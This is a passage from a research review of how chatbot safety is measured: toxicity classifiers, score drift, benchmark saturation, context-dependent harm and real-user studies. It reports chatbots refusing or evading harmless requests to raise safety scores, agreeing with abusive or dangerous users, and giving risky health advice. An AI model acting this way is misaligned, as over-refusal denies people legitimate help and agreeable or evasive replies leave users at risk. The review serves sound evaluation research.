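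Filtering also made the model worse on text in general. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the strictest filter cut accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. A safety score would not show this loss, and even human raters saw little difference in grammar or clarity.

A version of the output filter looked much gentler, raising loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. Welbl and colleagues prove that this is weak reassurance. If a filter accepts every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, a text's probability cannot fall below $\varepsilon$ times its original value. For a text of $n$ tokens, loss per token therefore rises by at most

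$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the limit is 0.046. A filter could make texts about female actors roughly 100 times rarer while hardly changing their measured loss.

### One tool for filtering and grading

Perspective was often used both to filter training data and to evaluate language models. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter training data, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 83 tested it as a baseline against other classifiers, and 18 were critiques. The first author sorted all the papers by hand. A language model, used as a check, assigned the same type of use to 80.3% of them.

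Researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, for example for DExperts, a method that steers a model away from toxic text, and then used Perspective to evaluate the systems they had trained. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. If Perspective wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, a model trained on those scores will avoid the dialect, and the model will then score better on Perspective as a result.

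Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective stopped working as a measure once it became the standard, a version of Goodhart's law. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence from Welbl and colleagues supports, because their human ratings still followed Perspective's average after heavy optimisation. The review also assigns each paper only one type of use, so it does not show how many models used Perspective as both a filter and an evaluation measure. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search, and that nobody has yet quantified it.

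### Scoring old text with a newer version

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not choose which version scored their text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and comparing the results with the published scores, which dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, but the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

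Many of the largest score changes in the newer version look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a line about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Several prompts with unusual spellings or compounds of swear words rose from below 0.3 to above 0.5.

Even an improvement to the classifier makes old and new scores incomparable. The human-written second halves of the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts had an average toxicity score of 0.38 when the dataset was published and 0.28 in 2023. If a chatbot had given the same text as its responses, its safety score would have risen from 62% to 72% even though the responses hadn't changed.

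Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford benchmark that keeps adding new models. Although HELM had been running for only about six months, 13 models got a new value for the proportion of toxic outputs and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models had moved past it. The least toxic models mostly kept their positions.

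The same problem can make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a technique for making GPT-2 less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. A few months after publication, rescoring the same outputs with Perspective gave 23.6%. A researcher who then tested an equally good method and compared it with the published figure would have found an apparent improvement of almost ten points. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rescore every system's outputs at the same time and to publish the outputs with the date of scoring. For benchmarks such as HELM, they recommend rescoring a fixed control set whenever a new model is added, and rescoring all the models if the control set's results have changed.

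### After Perspective closes

Perspective will be unavailable after December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to follow that advice with it. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with switching to another one. A developer who then wants to compare a new chatbot with one scored by Perspective will have to score both with a different classifier, which requires having kept the older chatbot's responses.

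Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026, to preserve some basis for comparison. Their archive gives Perspective's six scores for each text and the time of scoring, because Perspective has no public version number. It contains identifiers instead of the texts, so users must get the texts from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but it doesn't contain scores for new chatbot responses.

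Hartmann and colleagues find problems with every existing replacement for Perspective. Detoxify, the library that includes toxic-bert, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free but has a fixed list of 13 categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the name developers use to call it. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma use the definition of harm in the prompt, and developers may not record that prompt carefully.

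If a guard model has public weights, a developer can solve the version problem by keeping a copy of the weights and the exact prompt. Hartmann and colleagues recommend such models for now, with clear version numbers and, where possible, human labels. They also want a rule against using the same tool to label training data and grade the resulting models, because saving a copy of a guard does not make it independent of a chatbot it helped to train.

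Their criticism has limits, several of which they state. They did not test any replacement against their requirements or estimate what a better one would cost. Jigsaw also published far more about Perspective's data and biases than its closed competitors did about theirs, so the long list of known faults does not show that Perspective was worse than those competitors.

### What a gap between near-perfect scores can mean

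A safety test can also lose its value because the best chatbots all do well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to the highest level observed and the differences between them are within the noise. For two models with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_2(1-s_2)}{n}}.$$

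On 100 prompts, the two-point difference between scores of 99% and 97% has a standard error of two points, so chance could easily account for it. A developer needs about 1,130 prompts for a difference between 99% and 98% to reach the conventional 1.96 standard errors, and about 11,500 for a difference between 99.9% and 99.8%. Classifiers make tests of that size practical, but a gap that small could still arise because one chatbot's wording causes more false alarms.

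Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, most of which are not about safety. The count depends on their cautious choice to use $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$ in their formula, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating. With $n$, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order changed little.

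Several older safety tests have little room left at the top. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six leading models as of November 2025, with 1 as the maximum:

| Test | Prompts | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
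| HarmBench | 400 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The Stanford AIMS Lab, whose database gives these prompt counts, marks all four benchmarks as saturated in its entries *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team*, *XSTest* and *HarmBench*. A benchmark is saturated when it cannot rank the best models, so HarmBench can be saturated even though Grok-4 scored 0.40 on it. A saturated benchmark may still expose a weak model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise describes such benchmarks as useful for coarse filtering but unreliable for fine ranking.

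Other safety tests still separate models well. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports results for 14 models on prompts covering 335 kinds of risk, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Twelve scored between 0.17 and 0.89. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because a separate moderation filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those scores fairly describe the whole product, but they don't measure how the models themselves would respond.

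Newer prompts can restore some of the lost difficulty. With the same judge, scores averaged 0.06 lower on the English prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* than on the 2024 prompts, and Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also wrote the new prompts.

A near-perfect score can also come from refusing too much. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but complied with only 78% to 84% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The tested models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A chatbot could therefore gain the last point of its safety score by becoming less useful, and the score alone would not reveal this.

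OpenAI has moved to harder tests because its standard test of disallowed content is "relatively saturated", according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card attributes a small drop in the standard test's score on personal data to noise. The harder test, based on difficult conversations with users, showed statistically significant declines from GPT-4o to the main GPT-5 model on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures on sexual content to be of low severity.

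These harder tests are better for comparing models but worse for estimating safety in everyday use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

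## Why scoring one response at a time misses harm in dialogue

A classifier that scores only a chatbot's response gives the same words the same threat score, whatever the user wrote earlier. People often judge a response differently once they see the conversation. A score based on responses alone can therefore miss harm that depends on context, and it can penalise a good response for naming a danger.

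Suppose a user writes that he has drunk a bottle of wine and asks whether to drive home. Chatbot A replies, "Yes, I think you should." Chatbot B tells him not to, because he could kill himself or somebody else, and suggests a taxi. A classifier that sees only the responses might give A a threat score of 0.01 and B a score of 0.40, because B's response mentions killing. If these scores were typical of the two chatbots, A's safety score would be 99% and B's 60%.

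A's five words would be good advice to a user who asks whether to see a doctor about chest pain. If they do harm one time in 100, a score of 0.01 is calibrated. But on an app where users often describe dangerous plans, the same words might do harm 20 times in 100 and would still score 0.01.

B's problem also occurs in practice. OpenAI warns in the guide to its moderation service that a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The service can return separate results for the user's message and the chatbot's response, but the scores do not show whether the response endorsed the message or argued against it.

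Perspective scores a response without the rest of the conversation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also processes only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omits. This limit matters because current chatbots write long responses. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) collected 1,250 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, with a median length of 1,004 characters. Perspective would leave half of a response of that length unscored.

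### Judging replies with and without the conversation

The main controlled study of this problem, *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), is older than today's chatbots. It introduced DiaSafety, a dataset of about 11,500 message-reply pairs. Most pairs came from Reddit, and two early chatbots, DialoGPT and Blenderbot, wrote some of the other replies.

All the replies in the dataset seemed safe alone, but about 45% were unsafe in context. Crowd workers first judged each reply alone, and the researchers dropped any that seemed unsafe. The remaining replies then got a second label that took into account the message each one answered. For three of the five kinds of harm, three workers judged each message and reply together, and the majority decided. For the other two, a classifier supplied the labels, and human checks found at least 92% of them correct.

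The researchers then ran Detoxify and Perspective on the test pairs, first on the reply alone and then on the message and reply joined into one text:

| Classifier | Text scored | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Reply alone | 5.3% | 97.7% |
| Detoxify | Message and reply | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective | Reply alone | 6.3% | 96.7% |
| Perspective | Message and reply | 62.3% | 54.9% |

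The figures for replies alone are low partly because the researchers had already removed every reply that Detoxify scored above 0.3. The table therefore shows how badly these classifiers detect context-dependent harm, but not how common such harm is.

If one chatbot had written all the test replies, Detoxify would have left 96% of them unflagged when reading the replies alone, although only 55% were safe. Reading each message and reply together, it would have left 52% unflagged. This is close to the true share only because the errors cancel out. Detoxify misses four in ten unsafe replies and flags four in ten safe ones when it reads the joined text. Sun, Xu and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate to abuse in the users' messages. A chatbot that replied politely to abusive users would get a worse score because of the users' language.

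### Agreeing with an abusive or dangerous message

Facebook researchers had already encountered this failure while trying to make a chatbot safer. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into unsafe responses over 14-turn conversations. They then had each chatbot write the next response in 180 of these dialogues and asked three people to judge each response.

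The judges found only 55.0% of BlenderBot's responses in the adversarial conversations acceptable, whereas a classifier had flagged 1.8% of its responses in ordinary chat. The figures differ for at least two reasons. The adversarial conversations were harder, and people judged the responses instead of a classifier. But some of the failures are harmful only as replies to what the user said, so a classifier that scores each response alone would miss them. When a user said that he went to the park to take people's belongings while they weren't looking, BlenderBot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun", and asked whether he had any pets.

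Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured agreement separately from offensiveness. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 add a response to each. Five crowd workers per thread labelled each comment as offensive or not, and recorded whether it agreed with each earlier comment. Reddit users' replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time and with safe ones 13% of the time. The researchers suspect that people who disagree with an offensive comment often don't reply. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

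In a second test, two annotators judged responses to 250 offensive threads, and a third person settled their disagreements:

| Chatbot | Offensive responses | Responses that agree with the last comment |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| Blenderbot | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, retrained on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% |

Blenderbot was the least offensive of the chatbots tested, but it agreed with offensive comments the most, often with phrases like "I know right?" 26.0% of its responses agreed with an offensive comment and annotators judged only 13.6% offensive, so at least 12.4% agreed with an offensive comment without being judged offensive.

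Making a chatbot less offensive can make it agree with offensive comments more often. When Baheti and colleagues retrained DialoGPT on replies selected only for being safe, its offensive responses fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but its agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. These figures came from classifiers, and the agreement classifier was not very accurate. The result still fits the human ratings of Blenderbot, whose developers had trained it on polite and empathetic conversations.

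Counting context-dependent harm can also reverse a ranking. Sun, Xu and colleagues gave several chatbots the messages from DiaSafety and checked ten responses to each message. Detoxify, which scored each response on its own, flagged 6.7% of responses from the largest DialoGPT as unsafe, against 18.2% for the base version of Plato-2, another early chatbot. When the researchers averaged this rate with those for five context-dependent kinds of harm, DialoGPT came out worse, at 28.5% against 18.0%. These rates don't carry over to current chatbots, and the context-dependent ones rely on a classifier the researchers trained themselves.

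### Calm advice that puts the user at risk

A polite response can also overlook a danger to the user. DiaSafety calls this "risk ignorance", and its messages for this category include posts by people in distress. DialoGPT overlooked the risk in 40% to 45% of its responses to these messages, depending on the model's size. These figures are rough, because the annotators whose labels they rely on agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.24). Detoxify, which scored each response on its own, flagged only about 7% of DialoGPT's responses across all five categories as unsafe.

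Another category covers medical advice from chatbots not built for medicine. Sun, Xu and colleagues tried detecting it with an existing classifier for medical topics, and used a safety classifier for everything else. The share of unsafe replies they caught across the whole test set rose from 58.3% to 75.3%. But the share of safe replies left unflagged fell from 74.5% to 50.6%, because the topic classifier also flagged replies such as "maybe you should see a doctor".

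DiaSafety counts medical advice as unsafe whether or not it is correct, so these results don't show how well a classifier detects wrong advice. Detecting wrong advice is harder, because a correct dose and a fatal one may differ by a single digit. Even a judge that can read the whole conversation needs medical knowledge to tell them apart.

Correct advice may still be unsafe for a particular person. Skipping meals for a day is harmless for most adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares safety scores from LLM judges given a user's circumstances with scores from judges without that information. Both sets of scores reflected how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the response included adequate safeguards. The scores differed significantly, especially for highly vulnerable users, and the judges without the user's circumstances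 missed risks that the others found.

The researchers also tested whether users could close the gap by supplying the missing facts themselves. When they added realistic disclosures to the prompts, scores for highly vulnerable users improved slightly, but the gap remained. Language models gave all the scores, so the study shows that the information changes the scores a model gives, but not that the new scores match an expert's.

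### Harm that builds over many turns

Long conversations can become more dangerous in two ways, and scoring single responses can detect only the first, in which each new response is more likely to be unsafe. In the adversarial conversations of Xu and colleagues, the odds that a chatbot's message was unsafe rose by about 15% with each message, doubling about every five messages. The researchers think the crowd workers were discovering each chatbot's weaknesses. Averaged threat scores can reflect this trend if the sample includes the later parts of long conversations.

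Second, harm can come from the sequence of responses. Suppose a lonely user complains about her friends every evening for a month, and each time the chatbot sympathises and says they don't deserve her. Careful annotators might give each response a 2% chance of being harmful. The average over 30 evenings would still be 2%, even if the user had stopped seeing her friends by the end.

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, a monitor for this kind of gradual harm, designed with children and teenagers in mind. GAUGE uses the probabilities the chatbot computes while writing a response, rather than the finished text. At each token, it records the log-probability of every word on a fixed list of emotion words, including words the chatbot never writes. It then averages each word's log-probabilities over the response to get a list of numbers, $z$.

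The researchers then used labelled examples from DiaSafety to find a typical pattern for harmful responses, $\lambda$. Each harmful example moves $\lambda$ towards its own $z$, and each safe example moves it away. The main risk score for a new response is the cosine similarity between the two,

$$\cos(\lambda, z) = \frac{\lambda \cdot z}{\lVert\lambda\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert},$$

which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the response resembles the harmful examples. Because the chatbot has to compute its word probabilities anyway, GAUGE adds only 2% to 3% to the running time. It does need access to those probabilities, which outsiders often lack.

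Park and colleagues compared GAUGE with other classifiers on the parts of DiaSafety that concern emotional and mental health. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful dialogue scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.67 for GAUGE, 0.59 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.51 for HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. It was 0.34 for ToxicBERT, which means ToxicBERT tended to give safe dialogues higher scores than harmful ones.

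An AUROC of 0.67 is weak. GAUGE's best F1 score was 0.64, while a program that flagged every dialogue would get 0.62 if 45% of the test dialogues were harmful, as in DiaSafety overall. GAUGE also had the advantage of learning its pattern from the same dataset.

Each DiaSafety dialogue has only one message and one reply, so the comparison doesn't test whether GAUGE detects harm that builds up over many turns. A second test used 299 requests that were politely worded but unsuitable for children. GAUGE missed 18 of them and Llama Guard 3 missed 291. This test counted only misses, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

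Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE may score sympathetic replies as harmful. "I understand why you feel hopeless" could get a high risk score because it focuses on a negative emotion, although a counsellor might say the same. The fixed word list also makes GAUGE less sensitive to slang and emojis, which teenagers use a lot.

### Comparing each response with its prompt

A response-only average also doesn't show how a chatbot came to write a harmful response. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft studied this with 1,250 prompts, which annotators wrote to cover four kinds of harm (sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity, from safe to high. Either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with its content filters switched off. Annotators then rated each prompt and each response on the same severity scale.

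Severity fell from prompt to response in 61% of the pairs, stayed level in 36% and rose in 3%. The published counts also allow a breakdown by type of prompt:

| Prompt | Pairs | Severity fell | Stayed level | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 396 | – | 364 | 32 |
| Harmful | 854 | 763 | 83 | 8 |
| All | 1,250 | 763 | 447 | 40 |

In most of the pairs where the prompt and response were equally severe, both were harmless, so the 36% mainly reflects how many harmless prompts the annotators wrote. Only 83 responses to harmful prompts matched the prompt's severity.

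Scoring the responses alone would reduce all this to a single figure of 88.7% safe, because 141 responses were harmful. Of the 141, 32 followed harmless prompts and 109 followed harmful ones. To reduce the first group, the chatbot would need to add less gratuitous detail. To reduce the second, it would need to comply less often with harmful requests. A filter that checked responses only after a harmful prompt would miss all 32 in the first group, although 29 of them had the lowest level of harm.

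Two chatbots can have similar overall rates of harmful responses but produce them for a different mix of prompts. Hu and colleagues gave six models the same 600 public prompts and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. GPT-5 rated 14.3% of responses from Llama-3.3-70B harmful and 15.5% of those from DeepSeek-V3.1. Llama responded harmfully to 20.0% of the harmful prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 17.2% and 14.0% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 was poor at rating responses, so these figures may be inaccurate.

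A rise in severity from prompt to response is not always a failure. One prompt stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture. The response explained how the device crushed fingers, and the annotators rated it two levels more severe, though many readers would call it an ordinary history answer. A harmful reply can also count as a fall in severity, as the reply to the drunk driver would if annotators rated only its text, "Yes, I think you should". The data contain only single exchanges in English, written for the test, so the percentages don't describe everyday use.

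### Giving the classifier the conversation

Much of this criticism applies only to classifiers that take just the response as input. Guard models and LLM judges can process the conversation too, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how much that helps.

Sun, Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the DiaSafety dataset with and without the user's messages. Including the messages raised its average F1 score from 70.6% to 84.0%. The score rose from 63.0% to 85.2% for replies that offended the user indirectly, but only from 90.9% to 94.5% for medical advice, which is usually recognisable from the reply alone.

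On the adversarial dialogues of Xu and colleagues, a classifier that read several turns scored 80.8%, compared with 78.3% for one that read a single turn. Training on adversarial examples mattered far more, since the best classifier trained without them scored 61.5%. The two studies probably got different results because they used different examples. DiaSafety excludes replies that are unsafe on their own, while the adversarial dialogues contain many of them. Sun, Xu and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on such replies learns to ignore the context.

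More recent models still have this difficulty. The informed judges in *Safe for Whom?* needed facts that users may never mention. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge against their human labels, with a separate decision for each of the four kinds of harm. Its F1 score was 0.87 on prompts but only 0.31 on responses. Annotators had found harm in 146 of the 5,000 decisions about responses. GPT-5 flagged 303, but only 70 of those matched the annotators' labels, so it missed more than half of the harm they found.

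Of the judge's 233 false alarms, 143 were safe texts that used words associated with harm, including refusals and offers of crisis support. Most of the others were explanatory, such as medical or historical texts. Adding labelled responses to the judge's instructions as examples barely helped, with an average F1 score of 0.32. A much more capable judge than toxic-bert could therefore still label Chatbot B's warning about drunk driving as harmful.

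Giving a guard model the conversation can also create the opposite problem, in which the model scores the prompt instead of the response. A developer can check for both errors by pairing the same response with different messages. The score for "Yes, I think you should" should rise when the message changes from a question about chest pain to one about drunk driving. The score for a clear refusal should stay low whether the request is harmless or harmful.

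### Evasive replies

A chatbot can avoid all these forms of harm by refusing to engage, and this will improve its safety score. Xu and colleagues trained a version of BlenderBot to change the subject when a conversation became offensive. It asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested a random topic, such as paddleboarding. On 2,000 conversations from Reddit, it gave this kind of stock reply 97.2% of the time, and a classifier flagged only 0.1% of its responses.

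A test on ordinary chat could easily have missed the evasion, because the chatbot gave stock replies there only 0.4% of the time. People who compared it with the original BlenderBot found no significant difference in how engaging it was. The training also didn't make it reliably safe, since human judges accepted only 68.3% of its responses in the adversarial dialogues.

An evasive reply can put a user at risk. If the chatbot answered the drunk driver with a question about paddleboarding, the threat score would be close to 0, but he would get no warning. Newer models also give evasive replies, though blander ones. When a prompt asked how to write an article about a mass shooting, GPT-4 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." The annotators rated the response safe but gave it the lowest of three marks for relevance, because it neither explained the refusal nor offered an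 alternative, such as advice on responsible reporting.

Hu and colleagues found that 19 of the 29 responses with the lowest mark for relevance were generic refusals. But relevance can't replace a safety rating, because all eight responses that made an already harmful prompt worse received the highest mark for relevance. Publishing both ratings makes it harder for a chatbot to look good by evading every difficult message or complying with every request.

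## What deployed chatbots show

Most of the tests described so far used prompts that researchers chose. A company with its own app can instead score what its chatbots write to real users and see whether those users come back. Lu and colleagues did both with five chatbots on the Chai app to find out whether making a chatbot safer drives users away.

### The Chai experiment

All five chatbots were versions of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They differed in their training and in whether a filter checked their output. Some of the training text came from users of the Chai app, who can rewrite a chatbot's responses. For one chatbot, the researchers kept only the rewrites that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag for hate, sexual content or violence.

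| Chatbot | Training and filtering | Safety score | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-J trained on novels and other literature | 50.5% | – |
| Safer literature | Baseline plus training on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safe edits | Safer literature plus users' unflagged rewrites | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| All edits | Safer literature plus all users' rewrites | 45.7% | +27.6% |
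| All edits, filtered | All edits plus a filter that rejects unsafe responses | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Each chatbot had its own group of new users, and retention is the number who returned to the app after 30 days. The changes are relative to the baseline. If 10% of the baseline's users came back, +34.5% would mean that 13.5% of the last group did. Lu and colleagues do not publish the underlying rates. For the safety scores, they ran 10,000 responses from each chatbot's conversations through toxic-bert.

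They conclude that moderation can increase retention, and that a safety score between 62.2% and 70.2% is "optimal for maximal user retention".

### Why 50.5% does not mean that half the responses were harmful

The baseline's responses had an average threat score of 0.495. This equals the share of responses that were harmful only if toxic-bert is calibrated on them, and Lu and colleagues report no human labels that could show whether it is. If toxic-bert gave harmless responses an average score of 0.45 and harmful ones an average of 0.9, a chatbot with only 10% harmful responses would also average $0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.495$.

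The classifier may well give high scores to harmless text on this app. The baseline was trained on novels, and Chai's users talk to fictional characters, who may swear or threaten each other as part of a story. The classifier's documentation, Unitary's *Detoxify*, warns that the classifier will probably label a comment with swearing or insults as toxic, whatever the author's tone or intent.

Other chatbots have far lower toxicity scores. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared through public links. Detoxify gave the chatbots' messages an average toxicity of 0.0168, for a safety score of 98.3%. The average toxicity for Chai's baseline is about 30 times as high. Some of that gap is probably real, since an entertainment app and a general assistant produce different text, and people may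 avoid sharing their most offensive conversations.

Lu and colleagues don't say which label they used, and that choice could also matter. In the shared conversations, the chatbots' average probability was 0.0136 for obscenity and 0.0006 for threats.

A processing mistake could also produce scores near 50%. If a softmax were used instead of the six sigmoids, a response with a raw output of −7 for toxic and −9 for the other five labels would get 0.60 for toxic instead of 0.001. The paper gives too little detail to confirm or rule this out. It also has a placeholder "X" instead of the average response length.

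### Comparing the five safety scores

Lu and colleagues don't report margins of error, but with 10,000 responses per chatbot, chance cannot explain gaps of ten points or more. The gap between 60.0% and 62.2% is less certain, because responses from the same conversation tend to have similar scores.

A larger problem for the ranking is that each chatbot answered different messages. A chatbot that flirts will get more flirtatious replies, and users who enjoy that will write more, so more of the sampled responses will come from their conversations. On all five platforms that Yan and colleagues studied, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic chatbot messages, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. These correlations suggest that a chatbot's safety score depends partly on its users, though they don't show who influenced whom, since a shared topic could raise both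 scores.

Scoring each chatbot on its own conversations is the right way to estimate what its users receive. To compare how safely the five chatbots behave in the same situation, Lu and colleagues would also have needed to give them all the same messages.

The choice of scoring tool also matters, because Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool often disagree. *WildChat* (2024) applied both to real ChatGPT logs. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Such disagreements can change a ranking. In the shared conversations, Detoxify flagged more of Claude's messages than Grok's (6.4% versus 3.7%), while OpenAI's tool flagged fewer (3.1% versus 6.3%). Claude's figures are less certain because they come from only 946 conversations.

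### Whether safety raised retention

Two pairs of chatbots can be compared fairly directly, with opposite results for user retention. Adding a filter to the chatbot trained on all edits raised its safety score by 16.5 points, and about 5% more users came back. Filtering the edits before training, instead of using all of them, raised the score by 24.5 points, but about 5% fewer users came back. The second comparison is less direct because filtering also left less text to train on.

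The remaining comparisons mix safety with other changes. The chatbot trained on safer literature had more training than the baseline, and the next one also learned from users' rewrites. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that learning from the rewrites may have affected retention more than safety did.

Five chatbots are too few to support an optimal range of safety scores. The chatbot with the best retention scored 62.2%, and the next highest score was 70.2%, with no data in between. The least safe chatbot kept more users than the safest. Across all five, the correlation between safety score and retention is 0.22, but it would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant with a sample this small. The graph behind the claim of an optimal range covers what Lu and colleagues call "the safer models".

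They also give no margins of error for retention, but an earlier Chai experiment suggests how large these might be. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and reported retention gains with margins of about 4.5 points. If the groups in the safety study were similar in size, the filter's gain of 6.9 points would be about one and a half times the margin. That would be fairly strong evidence if the margin is a 95% interval, but weak evidence if it is a standard error.

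The same experiment shows that retention can rise by as much without any attempt to improve safety. Irvine and colleagues had a GPT-J chatbot write four responses to each message and showed the user the one that a second model predicted would best hold their interest. The most successful version raised retention by 30.3%. A safety filter might raise retention in a similar way, by removing responses that are unpleasant or just bad.

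Retention is also an imperfect measure of enjoyment, since people may return to an app because they feel unable to stop. A later paper from Chai, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), concedes that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest".

A strength of the experiment is that it measured what users did over a month, rather than asking a few raters whether a chatbot seemed engaging. If Chai assigned users at random, as Irvine and colleagues did, differences in retention between groups are due to the chatbots and chance, not to differences between the users. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that a filter can improve a chatbot's classifier score without a large loss of users. They don't show how many harmful responses the filter prevented, or that people came back because the chatbot was safer.

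### Health advice in real ChatGPT conversations

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) measured the safety of medical advice without a toxicity classifier. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. A program on each person's computer removed names and other identifying details before donation. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health.

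The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each response together with the previous five exchanges. It used the scales from *Safe for Whom?* to rate the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the response's safeguards, each from 1 to 7.

The judge then combined the ratings into an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). If likelihood and severity were both at least 5, the rules called for a score of 1 or 2. If severity was 6 or more, they called for a 2 or 3 even when harm was unlikely, though good safeguards could add a point. A small chance of catastrophe could therefore lower this score sharply, whereas it would barely change an average of probabilities.

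Each conversation received the score of its worst response. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella called a conversation high-risk if it scored 3 or less:

| Country | High-risk conversations | Users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 51.6% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 61.7% |

The median score was 6 in every country, so a typical conversation was very safe by this measure. The risk was concentrated in certain topics. Between 40% and 48% of conversations about managing a medical condition were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information.

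One of the researchers then studied samples of 100 conversations from each country. The judge had rated 128 of these 400 conversations high-risk, and the researcher identified a specific failure in each of those 128. Sixty-one contained incorrect or harmful advice, and 56 failed to refer the user to a professional or played down an urgent problem. In one, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease. In another, it recommended diet and exercise to a user with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. Such advice can be given in polite language, so a toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag it.

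This check covered only conversations that the judge flagged, so, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella state, it cannot reveal risky responses that the judge missed. They argue that missed cases would only make their estimates too low. That is true if nearly all of the judge's flags are correct, but one person checked them and knew that the judge had flagged those conversations. Clinicians could provide better evidence on both kinds of error by rating a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which were which.

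The rates also come only from crowdworkers who were willing to sell their chat histories, and those from India and Pakistan were mostly young men. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella caution against treating the percentages as national estimates. They had no data on anyone's health afterwards, so they describe the scores as measures of risk rather than harm.

### Adding what users had already disclosed

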